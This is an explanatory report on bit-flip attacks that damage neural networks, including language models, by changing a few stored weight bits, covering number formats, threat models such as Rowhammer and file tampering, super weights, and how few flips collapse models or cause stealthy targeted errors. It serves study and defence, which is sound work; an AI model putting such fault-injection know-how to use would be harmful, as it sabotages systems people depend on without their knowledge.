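# Attacks that degrade a neural network by changing a handful of its weights, and why the damage may go unnoticed

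## What is an attack on a network's weights, and who is assumed to carry it out?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many numbers, called weights, that are set by an automatic training process. A bit-flip attack damages the network by changing a few of the stored bits that make up the weights, leaving the surrounding software and nearly all of the weights unchanged. Researchers have studied this kind of deliberate damage since about 2017, first in small image classifiers and later in the large language models behind chatbots. In some experiments, changing a handful of bits wrecked the model. In others, the model kept working but got worse, which may be more troublesome because people can keep using it without knowing it has been damaged.

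### Weights, files and number formats

A network passes its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and sends the sums through an "activation function", for example one that turns negative numbers into zero. Many layers also add a learned number, the bias, to each sum. The last layer gives a score for each possible label or, in a language model, for each word that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers with the right ones and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until errors are acceptably rare.

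Researchers use "weight" and "parameter" more or less interchangeably for these learned numbers, and usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters. The ten models in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), by Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, range from a recognizer of spoken commands with about 22,600 weights to the language model Phi-4-Mini with 3.8 billion.

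Once training ends, the developer saves the weights in a file. A computer that runs the model loads them into its main memory, where they normally stay the same from one request to the next (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, *Terminal Brain Damage*, 2019). The smaller, faster memory on the processor chip may also hold copies of some weights. A flipped bit in main memory lasts until something overwrites it or someone reloads the model, whereas a flipped bit in the file comes back with every reload.

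Memory holds only zeros and ones, so each weight needs a code. The classic one is 32-bit floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit (s) gives the sign, eight bits (e) give the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number, and 23 bits (m) give the mantissa, which fills in the digits. The value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m / 2^23).

Hong and colleagues illustrate the format with the number 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2^−3. Flipping only the sign bit gives −0.15625. Flipping a single bit well down in the mantissa changes the number by a few millionths, which would affect hardly any calculation. But flipping only the highest exponent bit gives 1.25 × 2^125, or roughly a 5 followed by 37 zeros.

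Many models store their weights in shorter codes to save memory. Two 16-bit floating-point formats are common. FP16 has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, while BF16 has eight and seven. Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantization, and it often goes further, replacing floating-point numbers with small integers. A language model with 3.2 billion weights takes up 12.8 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight and 3.2 gigabytes at eight.

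Abumandour and colleagues give the usual rule that the integer z stands for the value s(z − z₀), where s is now a scale shared by a whole group of weights and z₀ is the integer that represents zero. If the scale is 0.01 and z₀ is 0, the eight-bit integer 16 stands for a weight of 0.16. Flipping its lowest bit gives 17, so the weight becomes 0.17. Flipping its highest bit gives −112, so the weight becomes −1.12. That change is serious, and it is the largest that one flip can cause in this weight, but it is far smaller than the jump to 10^37 in the floating-point example.

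Quantized models also usually keep some numbers in a format other than small integers. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular method for language models that runs over 99.9% of the matrix operations in eight-bit integers and handles unusually large values in 16 bits.

### The attack and the scores for damage

A bit-flip attack targets a model that was trained honestly. Abumandour and colleagues assume that the owner trained the model securely or got it from a trusted source, and that the attacker interferes later, on the machine that runs it. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, formally define the model as a string of B bits and an attack with k flips as reversing the bits at k different positions. A model with 3.2 billion eight-bit weights has about 26 billion bits, so an attack with 50 flips changes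 roughly one bit in 500 million.

Three better-known threats resemble this one. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate alteration that misleads an intact network. Data poisoning corrupts the examples from which a network learns, so its weights come out wrong during training. Theft of the weights gives someone else a copy but leaves the original unchanged. A California law on the largest AI models covers both theft and tampering. According to the National Law Review, it requires developers to address how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer".

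Flips can also be used to steal a network's weights. In *SNIFF*, Breier, Jap and colleagues (2020) simulated sign flips inside a network's calculations and worked out its secret weights from how the outputs changed. This report is about attacks meant to damage the network.

Most experiments measure damage by accuracy, the share of test questions that a model gets right. Hong and colleagues define the relative accuracy drop as the lost accuracy divided by the original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a drop of 0.25. They count a flip as damaging if the drop exceeds 0.1. Collapse is a loss so large that the model does no better than guessing or, if it writes text, produces gibberish. Partial degradation is a measurable loss in a model that still appears to work.

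Relative drops in accuracy are hard to compare across tests because the accuracy of random guessing varies. It is 25% on four-option questions and about 10% with ten equally common labels. In experiments by Abumandour and colleagues, the undamaged language model Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.2% on a four-option test, so a relative drop of 0.6 would reduce it to chance. One of their image classifiers started at 95.9% on ten labels, and the same relative drop would leave it at about 38%, which is poor but far above chance.

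Language models have a second common score, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a sample text, so lower is better. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) before seeing each one. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that appeared. A model that gave each of those tokens a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. The test uses ordinary text and doesn't require an answer key.

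### What the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change

A threat model is a description of the attacker. It matters because a result that holds for an attacker who knows everything and can change any bit may tell us little about one with limited knowledge and access. *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) divides the standard threat model into the attacker's knowledge, goal and budget. The kind of access is worth adding as a fourth, since the other three partly depend on it.

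Early work mostly aimed to collapse the network's accuracy. Hector and colleagues doubt that this is a sensible goal to measure. They argue that a ten-label classifier reduced to 25% accuracy is already unacceptable to any user, so an attacker has little reason to make many more bit flips to reduce it to 11%. They recommend measuring several goals, graded by severity. Hong and colleagues had already pointed out that an attacker who knows the model and can choose which bit to flip can tune the damage from minor to catastrophic.

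*SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attacker who wants a language model to give wrong answers in fluent, readable prose, because gibberish is easy to spot. This goal does not fit neatly into either collapse or partial degradation, because the model could fail nearly every question on a test and still seem fine to a casual reader.

Other attackers want to cause specific errors. *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019), an early example, makes an image classifier mislabel particular images while keeping overall accuracy high and changing few parameters. *TFL* (2026) applies the same goal to language models. The attacker picks certain prompts and the output they should produce, and tries to leave other answers intact. A backdoor is closely related. It is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a chosen trigger. All of these attackers want to avoid lowering general accuracy,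 so an owner who watches only the average score could miss the attack.

The usual assumption is that the attacker is white-box, meaning they know the model's structure and the exact value of every weight. This is realistic for many models, because anyone can download the weights of an openly released model. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) also cites research in which a few exchanges with a chatbot were enough to identify the open model behind it. The attacker can then do all the analysis on a private copy.

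The assumption that an attacker knows the weights is much less plausible when a company keeps them secret. It is also less plausible when an owner continues to train an open model on new data, because the attacker's copy no longer matches the one in use. Abumandour and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work. They assume an attacker who knows the network's structure but none of its weight values. Of the ten earlier attacks they compare with their own, only two did not need the weight values, and those two corrupted program code rather than weights.

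Galil and colleagues assume an attacker who can read and write the stored weights but has no test data and, in the strictest version, cannot run the model even once. Hong and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows nothing about the model and can cause a bit flip but cannot predict its effect.

Access comes in several forms, and they suit quite different people:

- **A shared machine.** Hong and colleagues imagine a cloud server on which the attacker rents one virtual machine and the victim's model runs in another. The attacker needs no special privileges and relies on Rowhammer, a flaw of memory chips by which repeated access to one row of cells can flip bits in nearby rows.
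- **Physical access.** In *SNIFF* the attacker is a customer who legally buys a few devices with the model inside and disturbs the chip with laboratory equipment. Phones and other devices outside data centers are also the setting of *SilentStriker*, which notes that they usually lack error-correcting code (ECC), the extra stored bits that let memory detect and repair some flips.
- **Administrator rights, or something close to them.** Galil and colleagues list malicious software with the highest privileges, compromised firmware, and plugged-in devices that can write to memory directly.
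- **The model file.** Somebody who breaks into the storage system can edit the weights before the computer ever loads them.

The last two attackers could delete or replace the whole model, so they need a reason to change only two or three bits. Galil and colleagues argue that a few changes are harder to detect, and that even a victim who notices the model has got worse may not find the cause. This is plausible if the victim looks only at the model's behavior. Making few changes helps less against an integrity check, which compares a short fingerprint of the stored weights with the correct one, because a good fingerprint changes no matter how many weights the attacker altered.

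An attacker who relies on hardware faults can flip only a small number of bits. Galil and colleagues mainly consider ten flips or fewer, and *TFL* sets its limit at under 50. Yet Hector and colleagues found that papers hardly ever stated a maximum and let the attacker keep flipping bits until the model's accuracy was no better than chance. They consider the missing limit a real defect, because most ways of causing hardware faults produce only a limited number of them.

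Papers differ on how precisely an attacker can choose which bits to flip. *SilentStriker* assumes precise flips at chosen places in memory. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) says that Rowhammer does not give attackers full control over the number or exact location of the flips, and that the most common tools typically manage a single one. Hong and colleagues analyze both a "surgical" attacker who can hit an intended bit and a "blind" one who can't. Much of the literature avoids the problem by simulating the flips, using software to change bits in a test copy of the model without attacking any hardware. Such an experiment can show what a given change does to a model, but not whether anyone could make that change on a real machine.

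### From accidental faults to deliberate ones

Hardware sometimes flips bits without any attacker. A high-energy particle can strike a chip and change a stored value, which engineers call a soft error. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) injected soft errors into simulations of the specialized chips that run neural networks and traced them to the output, looking for silent data corruption, where a hardware error produces a wrong result without raising an alarm. The same group recalled in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (2025) that before this work, people had believed networks were largely resilient to soft errors. The study of accidental faults has since become a large field. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023),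 a review that was later extended, covers 220 articles from January 2019 to March 2024.

The idea of causing faults on purpose came from attacks on cryptography. Disturbing a chip while it encrypts a message can produce a faulty result that reveals information about the secret key. *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks by changing either a single bias or other internal parameters so that the network mislabeled its input. Breier and colleagues later called this the seminal work on deliberate faults in neural networks, though the attack was done entirely in software.

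The first physical attack followed a year later. In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) opened the casing of a cheap microcontroller and fired a laser at the chip while it ran a very small network with 19 inputs and 10 outputs. The pulses made the chip skip instructions, so some activation functions gave wrong results. The attack disturbed the calculation but did not change the stored weights.

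Two papers in 2019 then focused on the bits that store the weights. One, by Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues, named the bit-flip attack, and Hector and colleagues call the paper a milestone. It introduced the idea of choosing bits by their estimated effect on the network's errors, and applied it to quantized networks, where a single flip can change a weight by only a limited amount. In its best-known result, flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

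*Terminal Brain Damage*, by Hong and colleagues, introduced a systematic survey of single bit flips. In eight small networks, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and measured the effect. In eleven larger ones, they estimated the damage from selected bits or samples. Most of the 19 networks had at least one parameter in which a single flip reduced accuracy by over 90%. The paper also connected the survey to a practical attack by examining what Rowhammer could do to a model on a shared server. It argued against a belief of the time that a network's well-documented tolerance of random damage would also make it hard for an attacker to ruin.

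## Why can a few weights matter when networks survive so much random damage?

Decades of evidence suggested that neural networks could tolerate damage to many of their weights. In 1990 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla published *Optimal Brain Damage*, a method for working out which weights a trained network can do without. Engineers routinely delete such weights to make networks smaller, a process called pruning. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, cite research in which language models could lose 30–50% of their weights, without retraining, before quality fell sharply. Random errors also looked fairly harmless. Hong and colleagues describe an earlier test in which errors in 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%.

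A handful of flipped bits can ruin the same kind of network partly because an attacker looks for the worst case, while tests of random damage measured the average. The size of each change also matters. Pruning changes each weight only a little, because most weights are already small, whereas a flipped bit can make a weight enormous.

### Average damage and the worst case

Hong and colleagues sampled weights from VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and flipped the highest exponent bit of each, one at a time. About 42% of these flips reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than a tenth. An attacker who knows the weights can pick one of these flips. Flipping a random bit of a random weight has at least a 1.3% chance (42% divided by 32 bits) of doing as much harm. A single random flip will therefore probably go unnoticed, but 50 of them have about an even chance of including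 a damaging one.

By the same arithmetic, we would expect about 35 of 2,600 random flips in 32-bit weights to cause damage, so the older test's result looks odd. The errors in that test were presumably milder than raw flips in floating-point numbers, which makes it weaker evidence of toughness than it seems.

Random flips also did little harm on average in more recent experiments on language models. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit per trial while three language models with 4 to 9 billion weights took 13 tests. Averaged over the models, a flip in a weight usually lowered accuracy by about two percentage points or less. The largest average loss was five points, on a programming test.

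Averages like these can hide rare, severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials that each randomly flipped about three in every 10,000 bits of a small language model with 8-bit weights. Most trials left perplexity near its normal value, but it rose above 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst. The researchers then found single bits that could reproduce such a failure when flipped alone.

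Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, saw something similar in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. In one experiment they flipped only the highest exponent bit of randomly chosen 16-bit numbers, and ran 100 trials at each error rate. The model did little better than guessing in ten of the trials averaging about 1.5 flips, and in one of the trials averaging 0.15. Both results imply that roughly one such flip in 15 does this much damage. However, the test involved 156 billion activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes while it runs, and only a billion weights. Nearly all of the flips must have hit activations, so the figure may not hold for stored weights.

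Networks can also take only so much random damage. In *SANAI* (2026), unprotected language models did no better than guessing when one bit in 100 was wrong. If each weight has 16 bits, that rate alters about 15% of the weights. Pruning can remove more than that, so the harm must depend on more than the number of weights damaged.

### What one flip does to one number

The 32-bit formula also works for FP16 numbers, with 15 in place of 127 and 2^10 in place of 2^23. The number 0.5 is 2^−1, so its stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits gives 11110, which is 30, and the number becomes 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768. Flipping the lowest bit of the mantissa, also called the fraction, changes 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 + 1/1,024), or about 0.5005.

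In a signed 8-bit integer, the highest bit counts for −128. Flipping that bit in 5 (00000101) gives 10000101, which is 5 − 128 = −123.

| Stored number | Flipped bit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in FP16 | lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |
| 0.5 in FP16 | highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| 0.5 in FP16 | sign bit | −0.5 |
| 0.5 in FP16 | second-highest exponent bit | about 0.002 |
| 0.5 in FP16 | highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
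| 5 in an 8-bit integer | lowest bit | 4 |
| 5 in an 8-bit integer | sign bit | −123 |

Ko and colleagues give the general rule for how much a bit flip changes a number. Flipping a fraction bit changes the number by at most half its size, and flipping the sign bit changes it by exactly twice its size. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^p), where p is the bit's position in the exponent, counting from zero at the low end. For the highest exponent bit of BF16, p is 7 and the factor is 2^128, so flipping that bit turns 0.5 into 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38.

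Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes the number larger, and flipping it from 1 to 0 makes it smaller. Most weights are smaller than 2, so their highest exponent bit is 0 and the next few are usually 1. Flipping one of those 1s shrinks the weight almost to zero, which has about the same effect as pruning it. Hong and colleagues counted damaging flips by direction in five networks, and every such flip turned a 0 into a 1.

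Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the highest exponent bit accounts for much of the average harm from random flips. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the language model Phi scored 84.0% when undamaged and 62.8% when a flip hit that bit of an FP16 activation. If the other 15 bits made no difference, random flips would lower the score by a sixteenth of that gap on average, or 1.3 points, which matches the measured drop for random flips in activations. The match is partly luck, since scores for the other bits varied by several points, but it is consistent with many flips being harmless and a few being very harmful.

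Huang and colleagues also ranked number formats by how well the models recovered from errors. From best to worst, the order was quantized integers, FP16, 32-bit floating point and BF16. BF16 has as many exponent bits as the 32-bit format but half as many bits in total, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit the exponent as in the 32-bit format.

Integer weights withstand bit flips well because one flip can change an 8-bit integer by at most 128 steps. Quantization normally sets the scale to fit the largest weights in the group, so even after the largest possible change, the damaged weight is at most slightly bigger than the largest healthy ones.

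### Small changes, large changes and the loss

The pruning method of 1990 relies on a standard approximation from calculus. Let L(w) be the loss, a measure of the network's errors on some set of examples, when the weights have the values w. If each weight i changes by a small amount δᵢ, then

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training ideally ends where small steps no longer reduce the loss, so the gradients are close to zero, and so is the middle term. The curvature hᵢᵢ measures how fast the loss climbs as weight i moves away from its trained value. When i and j differ, hᵢⱼ measures how much the effect of changing weight i depends on a change in weight j.

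LeCun, Denker and Solla ignored the gradients and the cross terms. Deleting weight i means δᵢ = −wᵢ, so the estimated increase in loss is ½ hᵢᵢ wᵢ². On this estimate, a weight is safe to delete if it is very small or if the loss barely depends on it.

The formula also shows why random and chosen damage can differ so much. Suppose an invented network has a million weights and no cross terms, with a curvature of 1,000 for one weight and 0.001 for each of the others. The average curvature is about 0.002. If we spread a change of a given total size randomly over all the weights, the expected increase in loss is proportional to that average. If we put the whole change into the sensitive weight, the loss increases 500,000 times as much.

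But the approximation uses only the gradients and curvatures at the trained weights, so it is reliable only close to them, and a jump from 0.5 to 32,768 is far outside that range. Suppose a neuron, meaning one of the sums in a layer together with its activation function, has a sum of −3 on every example, including 0.5 from a weight of 0.5 whose input is 1. The activation function turns the negative sum into zero, so a slight change in the weight doesn't change the output. The gradient and the curvature are therefore both zero, and the formula predicts that changing the weight has no effect. After the flip, the sum is 32,764.5, and the neuron passes this number on to the next layer.

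The formula can also predict far too much damage. In this flip, δ² is over a billion, so even a tiny curvature gives a huge estimate, but later steps in the network may remove or limit the value.

### How an error spreads

A wrong weight does harm only if its effects reach the output. In an image classifier, one weight can affect the whole picture because the early layers slide small grids of weights, known as kernels, across the image to detect simple features such as edges. A minimal edge detector has the weights −1 and 1, so it subtracts the brightness of one pixel from that of its neighbor and gives zero wherever the brightness is uniform. Flipping the sign of the −1 makes the detector add the two instead, so it responds strongly to a blank wall. Galil and colleagues illustrate the problem with one flipped sign in an early edge detector. The kernel produces a corrupted version of the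 image, which is passed to all the later layers.

This helps explain a disagreement about sign flips. Hong and colleagues concluded that flipping a sign cannot cause severe damage because it changes a typical weight by at most two, but Galil and colleagues attack networks by flipping only signs. Hong and colleagues tested one flip at a time, and their full survey covered only small networks. Galil and colleagues choose a few weights that much of the network depends on.

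Some errors disappear before they reach the network's output. An activation function that turns negative sums into zero also removes an error that makes a sum hugely negative. When Hong and colleagues replaced this function in a small network with one that lets negative values through, the share of weights with a damaging bit rose from 50% to 99%.

Language models also have a step that one might expect to limit huge values. They represent each token by a vector, a long list of numbers, and normalize it before each block of calculations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of normalization that multiplies every number in the vector h by √d / ‖h‖, where d is the count of numbers and ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. After this step, no number in the vector can exceed √d.

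For a vector h of d = 4,096 numbers, each either 1 or −1, both √d and ‖h‖ are 64, so normalization changes nothing. If an error raises one of the numbers to 32,768, normalization reduces it to 64 and divides all the others by 512. The result contains no enormous values, but almost everything the other numbers represented is lost.

The error also persists because each block adds its output to the vector it received, so an outlier stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it. Ko and colleagues point out that attention, which combines information from different tokens in a language model, can also spread the bad value from one token to others.

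Some stored numbers each affect many calculations. A normalization step usually has a learned multiplier for each position in the vector, and a quantized model has a scale for each group of weights, so flipping one bit can change many values. Experiments have found damage concentrated in small, high-precision sets of numbers. But not every shared value is dangerous, since Hong and colleagues saw negligible damage when they corrupted the stored averages that image classifiers use for normalization.

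The evidence on where errors do the most harm is mixed. Galil and colleagues found early layers especially critical, which makes sense because every later layer depends on them. Huang and colleagues found the reverse for errors in activations. On a test of science questions, Phi scored between 81.3% and 82.2% when the error struck one of its first 29 blocks, and slightly above 80% when it struck one of the last three. They attribute this to self-correction, since later blocks can dampen an earlier error but no block follows the last one. The gap is small, and an error in one activation is brief, whereas a wrong weight affects every token. I suspect well-chosen flips overwhelm the correction that works for random ones, but neither experiment tests this directly.

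Huang and colleagues also found that a layer which compresses a long vector into a shorter one is more fragile than a layer which expands it. Their explanation is that compression concentrates an error that expansion would spread thinly over many numbers. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts ("experts") for each token, were less sensitive to wrong weights, since an error in an idle expert has no effect. But *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts play a pivotal role.

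### Single weights that a language model depends on

The same is true of individual weights in some language models. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight, which they call a super weight, could raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Removing a weight sets it to zero, as pruning does, so the damage cannot come from an enormous new value.

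Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment. For five models, they used super weights that Yu and colleagues had already identified, and setting between one and six of these weights to zero wrecked each model's text prediction. In Mistral-7B, zeroing one weight reduced accuracy on a four-option science test from 80.3% to 25.6%. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, yet it still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly, down from 73.3%. The test only requires a model to rate the right option above three wrong ones, which it may manage even when it can no longer write coherent text.

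Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two of the largest weights in five other models, with almost no effect, and conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. However, they chose these weights by size alone, unlike in the first five models. The experiment shows that a large weight need not be important, but these models could still have super weights elsewhere.

These few weights seem to matter because of their connection with very large activations. In normal operation, a few activations inside a language model can be thousands of times larger than the rest, and Yu and colleagues traced these outliers back to super weights. Sun and colleagues found that in several Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks create the outliers, the middle blocks pass them along, and late blocks cancel them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise describes them as emerging abruptly within one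 layer. They appear mainly on the first token of a text. In the models that Sun and colleagues examined, over 98% of the vocabulary produced them when placed first.

After normalization, the vectors that contain these outliers are all nearly the same, so the model can use them as a constant. Sun and colleagues compare this constant to a hidden set of parameters, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes it as an implicit bias for attention. Attention has to distribute a fixed total among the available tokens, even when none is relevant, and many models put the surplus on the first token. Researchers call this an attention sink. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), removing the step that creates the very large activations in Llama 3 8B made the sinks disappear. Deleting a super weight plausibly disrupts attention in the same way.

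Language models do not have to work like this. When Sun and colleagues trained models from scratch with an extra normalization step, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, perplexity improved slightly, and nearly as many attention sinks remained. Even an existing model can apparently be patched to work without its super weight. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting one from OLMo-1B and training a small patch that recovered around 93% of the lost performance without restoring the weight.

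The loss formula suggests why weights with large inputs are so sensitive. A weight's contribution to a sum is the weight times its input, so its curvature grows with the square of the input. Other things being equal, a weight whose input is 1,000 times as large as another's has about a million times the curvature. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a related idea to choose which weights to delete. It scores each weight by its size times the size of its input and deletes those with the lowest scores. This works significantly better than deleting the smallest weights.

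### How large must a change be to alter an answer?

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove two results about which weight changes are too small to matter. Both results measure the size of a change by the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Both depend on the margin γ, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The network's answer changes when the margin falls below zero.

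Their first result gives the exact minimum for changes to a single layer, provided one can work backward from the desired output through the later layers. For one input, the minimum is the size of the required shift in the layer's output divided by the size of the layer's input, so large inputs again make a layer more sensitive. In the last layer, the smallest shift that produces a tie lowers the correct score by γ/2 and raises its rival by γ/2, where γ is the margin between them. This shift has size γ/√2, so the smallest sufficient weight change is γ / (√2 ‖z‖), where z is the input to the layer. With a margin of 2 and an input of size 10, it is about 0.14.

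Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer network. The calculated minimum change ranged from 0.10 to 0.42, depending on the layer. They then trained one layer at a time to change the network's answer while keeping the change to the layer's weights small. No attempt succeeded with a change below the minimum, and the closest came within about 6% of it.

The second result covers changes to any number of layers in almost any network, but it gives only a lower bound. The weights must change by at least γ / (√2 L) to change the network's answer, where L is the greatest rate at which the network's scores can change as the weights change.

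The bound was loose when Evans and Tanner tested it on one image in ResNet18, an image classifier, by pruning more and more of the weights. The margin was 2.55 and they estimated L at about 563, which gives a bound of 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights made a change of 0.0020, which is too small to alter the label. From 11% onward the bound no longer ruled out a new label, but the label changed only at 17%, when the size of the change had reached 0.091, almost 30 times the bound.

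The test has two weaknesses. The researchers trained this network to give a wrong answer after pruning, so an ordinary network might withstand more change. They also estimated L from the network's behavior near particular weight values, but a strict guarantee needs an L that holds for every change under consideration. The value 0.0032 is therefore an estimate of the safe region, not a guaranteed bound.

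The bound is still useful for comparing bit flips. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of an FP16 weight of 0.5 changes it by 0.0005, well below the bound. Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight with a scale of 0.01 changes it by 1.28, which is 400 times the bound, and flipping the highest exponent bit of the FP16 weight changes it by ten million times the bound. For this image, the bound shows that the mildest flips are harmless, but it cannot rule out harm from the ones an attacker would choose.

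## How few changes have wrecked a model in experiments?

Researchers have flipped a single bit in language models with up to 30 billion weights and seen test scores fall to zero. In most such studies, the researchers know every weight, estimate which flips would raise the model's errors most, try the leading candidates on a copy of the model and report the most damaging. Two attacks from 2026 assume less knowledge and still need at most a few dozen flips in simulation.

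### Image classifiers

In 2019, Hong and colleagues counted how many weights in a network could cause serious damage if changed alone. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping a single one of its bits could reduce accuracy by more than a tenth. In 18 of their 19 image classifiers, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. In the other, whose activation function lets negative values through, nearly all were. Doubling the width of a network's layers roughly quadrupled the number of vulnerable weights but left their share almost unchanged. The figures for the five largest networks are estimates from samples of 20,000 weights, because a full test of VGG16 would have taken about 942 days.

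An attacker may not need the victim's own weights, because developers often take a public network, keep its first layers and retrain the rest for a new task. When Hong and colleagues did this, every vulnerable weight in the layers they kept stayed vulnerable, as did over half of those in the retrained layers.

These networks stored their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantizing a network that reads handwritten digits cut the share of vulnerable weights from 50% to 1–2%. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) concentrated on quantized networks because they considered floating-point ones too easy to attack. Flipping the highest exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to make a floating-point ResNet-18 classifier malfunction.

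One experiment attacked 8-bit versions of four networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It counted a network as ruined once its accuracy fell below 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Over five trials, the median number of bit flips needed was 17 for AlexNet, 13 for ResNet-18, and 11 for both ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, so the larger ResNets were no harder to ruin. By contrast, flipping 100 random bits in ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

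Rakin and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows all the weights and has a small sample of images (256 in these tests) but not the training data. The number of bit flips needed varied with the choice of images. On a simpler test with ten labels, an 8-bit ResNet-32 did no better than guessing after 8 flips in one trial and 31 in another.

Later work on ResNet-50 shows that the count also depends on the search. Rakin and colleagues reported 11 flips, but Galil and colleagues list 5 for the same method. Galil and colleagues' own attack took 8 flips without running the network, and 1 flip when it could run the network once on random input. All of these attacks destroyed over 99% of the network's accuracy. The comparison is a little shaky because Galil and colleagues' paper presents the same figures as results for 8-bit networks in one place and for full-precision networks in another. Each count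 is only an upper limit, since a better search might find fewer flips that do the same damage.

The weakness affects many networks, including newer ones. Galil and colleagues flipped the signs of ten chosen weights in each of 48 image classifiers, and 43 of them lost more than 60% of their accuracy. One sign flip also reduced the main score of Mask R-CNN, a network that locates objects in photographs, from 0.38 to 0.01. Random sign flips did far less damage, and many classifiers barely changed after 100,000 of them, though 16 especially fragile ones lost at least half their accuracy.

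*Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (Levy, Benedek and Sharif, 2024) reports an even starker contrast between chosen and random flips. In two networks that read handwritten digits, one chosen flip caused a relative accuracy drop of 0.82 to 0.88, and one random flip caused a drop of 0.00. The 0.00 is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. The random flips apparently hit the highest exponent bit of a weight, and flipping that bit did damage in over 40% of the weights that Hong and colleagues sampled. If 40% of such flips did damage here too, the random flips in all 15 runs would be harmless only about once in 2,000 attempts. Perhaps they hit a different bit, such as the sign.

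### Language models

Language models have many more weights than these classifiers, and some researchers expected the redundancy to protect them. Early evidence seemed to support this. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) describes a study by Abeer Almalky and colleagues that flipped the signs of 500 chosen weights in Qwen-1.8B, a language model with 1.8 billion weights. The model still scored 94% on a test of classifying movie reviews as positive or negative.

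*AttentionBreaker* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) flipped three bits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with each weight stored in 8 bits. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, fell from 67.3% to 0%, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose by a factor of 100,000.

Guo and colleagues then reduced the number of flips to one. They also attacked Qwen-1.8B, the model that had withstood 500 sign flips, and a single flip lowered its score on the same movie-review test to 0%. The earlier result had shown only that one search method, limited to sign bits, had failed to find flips that would break the model.

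Their main experiment covered seven openly released models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. They assumed a white-box attacker with 200 sample questions. They also required the changed weight to stay between the smallest and largest healthy weights in its layer, so a simple check for enormous values would miss it. With weights in the BF16 format, one bit flip cut every model's score from 53–77% to 0% on MMLU and from 83–96% to 0% on the movie reviews.

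It is surprising that such a small change could do this, because when Levy and colleagues imposed the same restriction on their digit readers, one flip did nothing and it took 70 to cause a relative drop of about 0.85. The super weights described earlier may explain the difference, since some language models collapse when a single weight becomes zero. However, when Guo and colleagues excluded the part of Llama-3.1-8B where the harmful bits clustered, they still found 18 others that could each wreck the model.

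Quantized models were somewhat harder to wreck when the attack could flip bits only in their 8-bit integers. One flip was enough in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test, and the other three took three to seven. When the attack could also flip bits in the numbers that quantization leaves in a 16-bit format, one flip was enough every time. Guo and colleagues consider the second case more realistic because a real quantized model contains both kinds of number.

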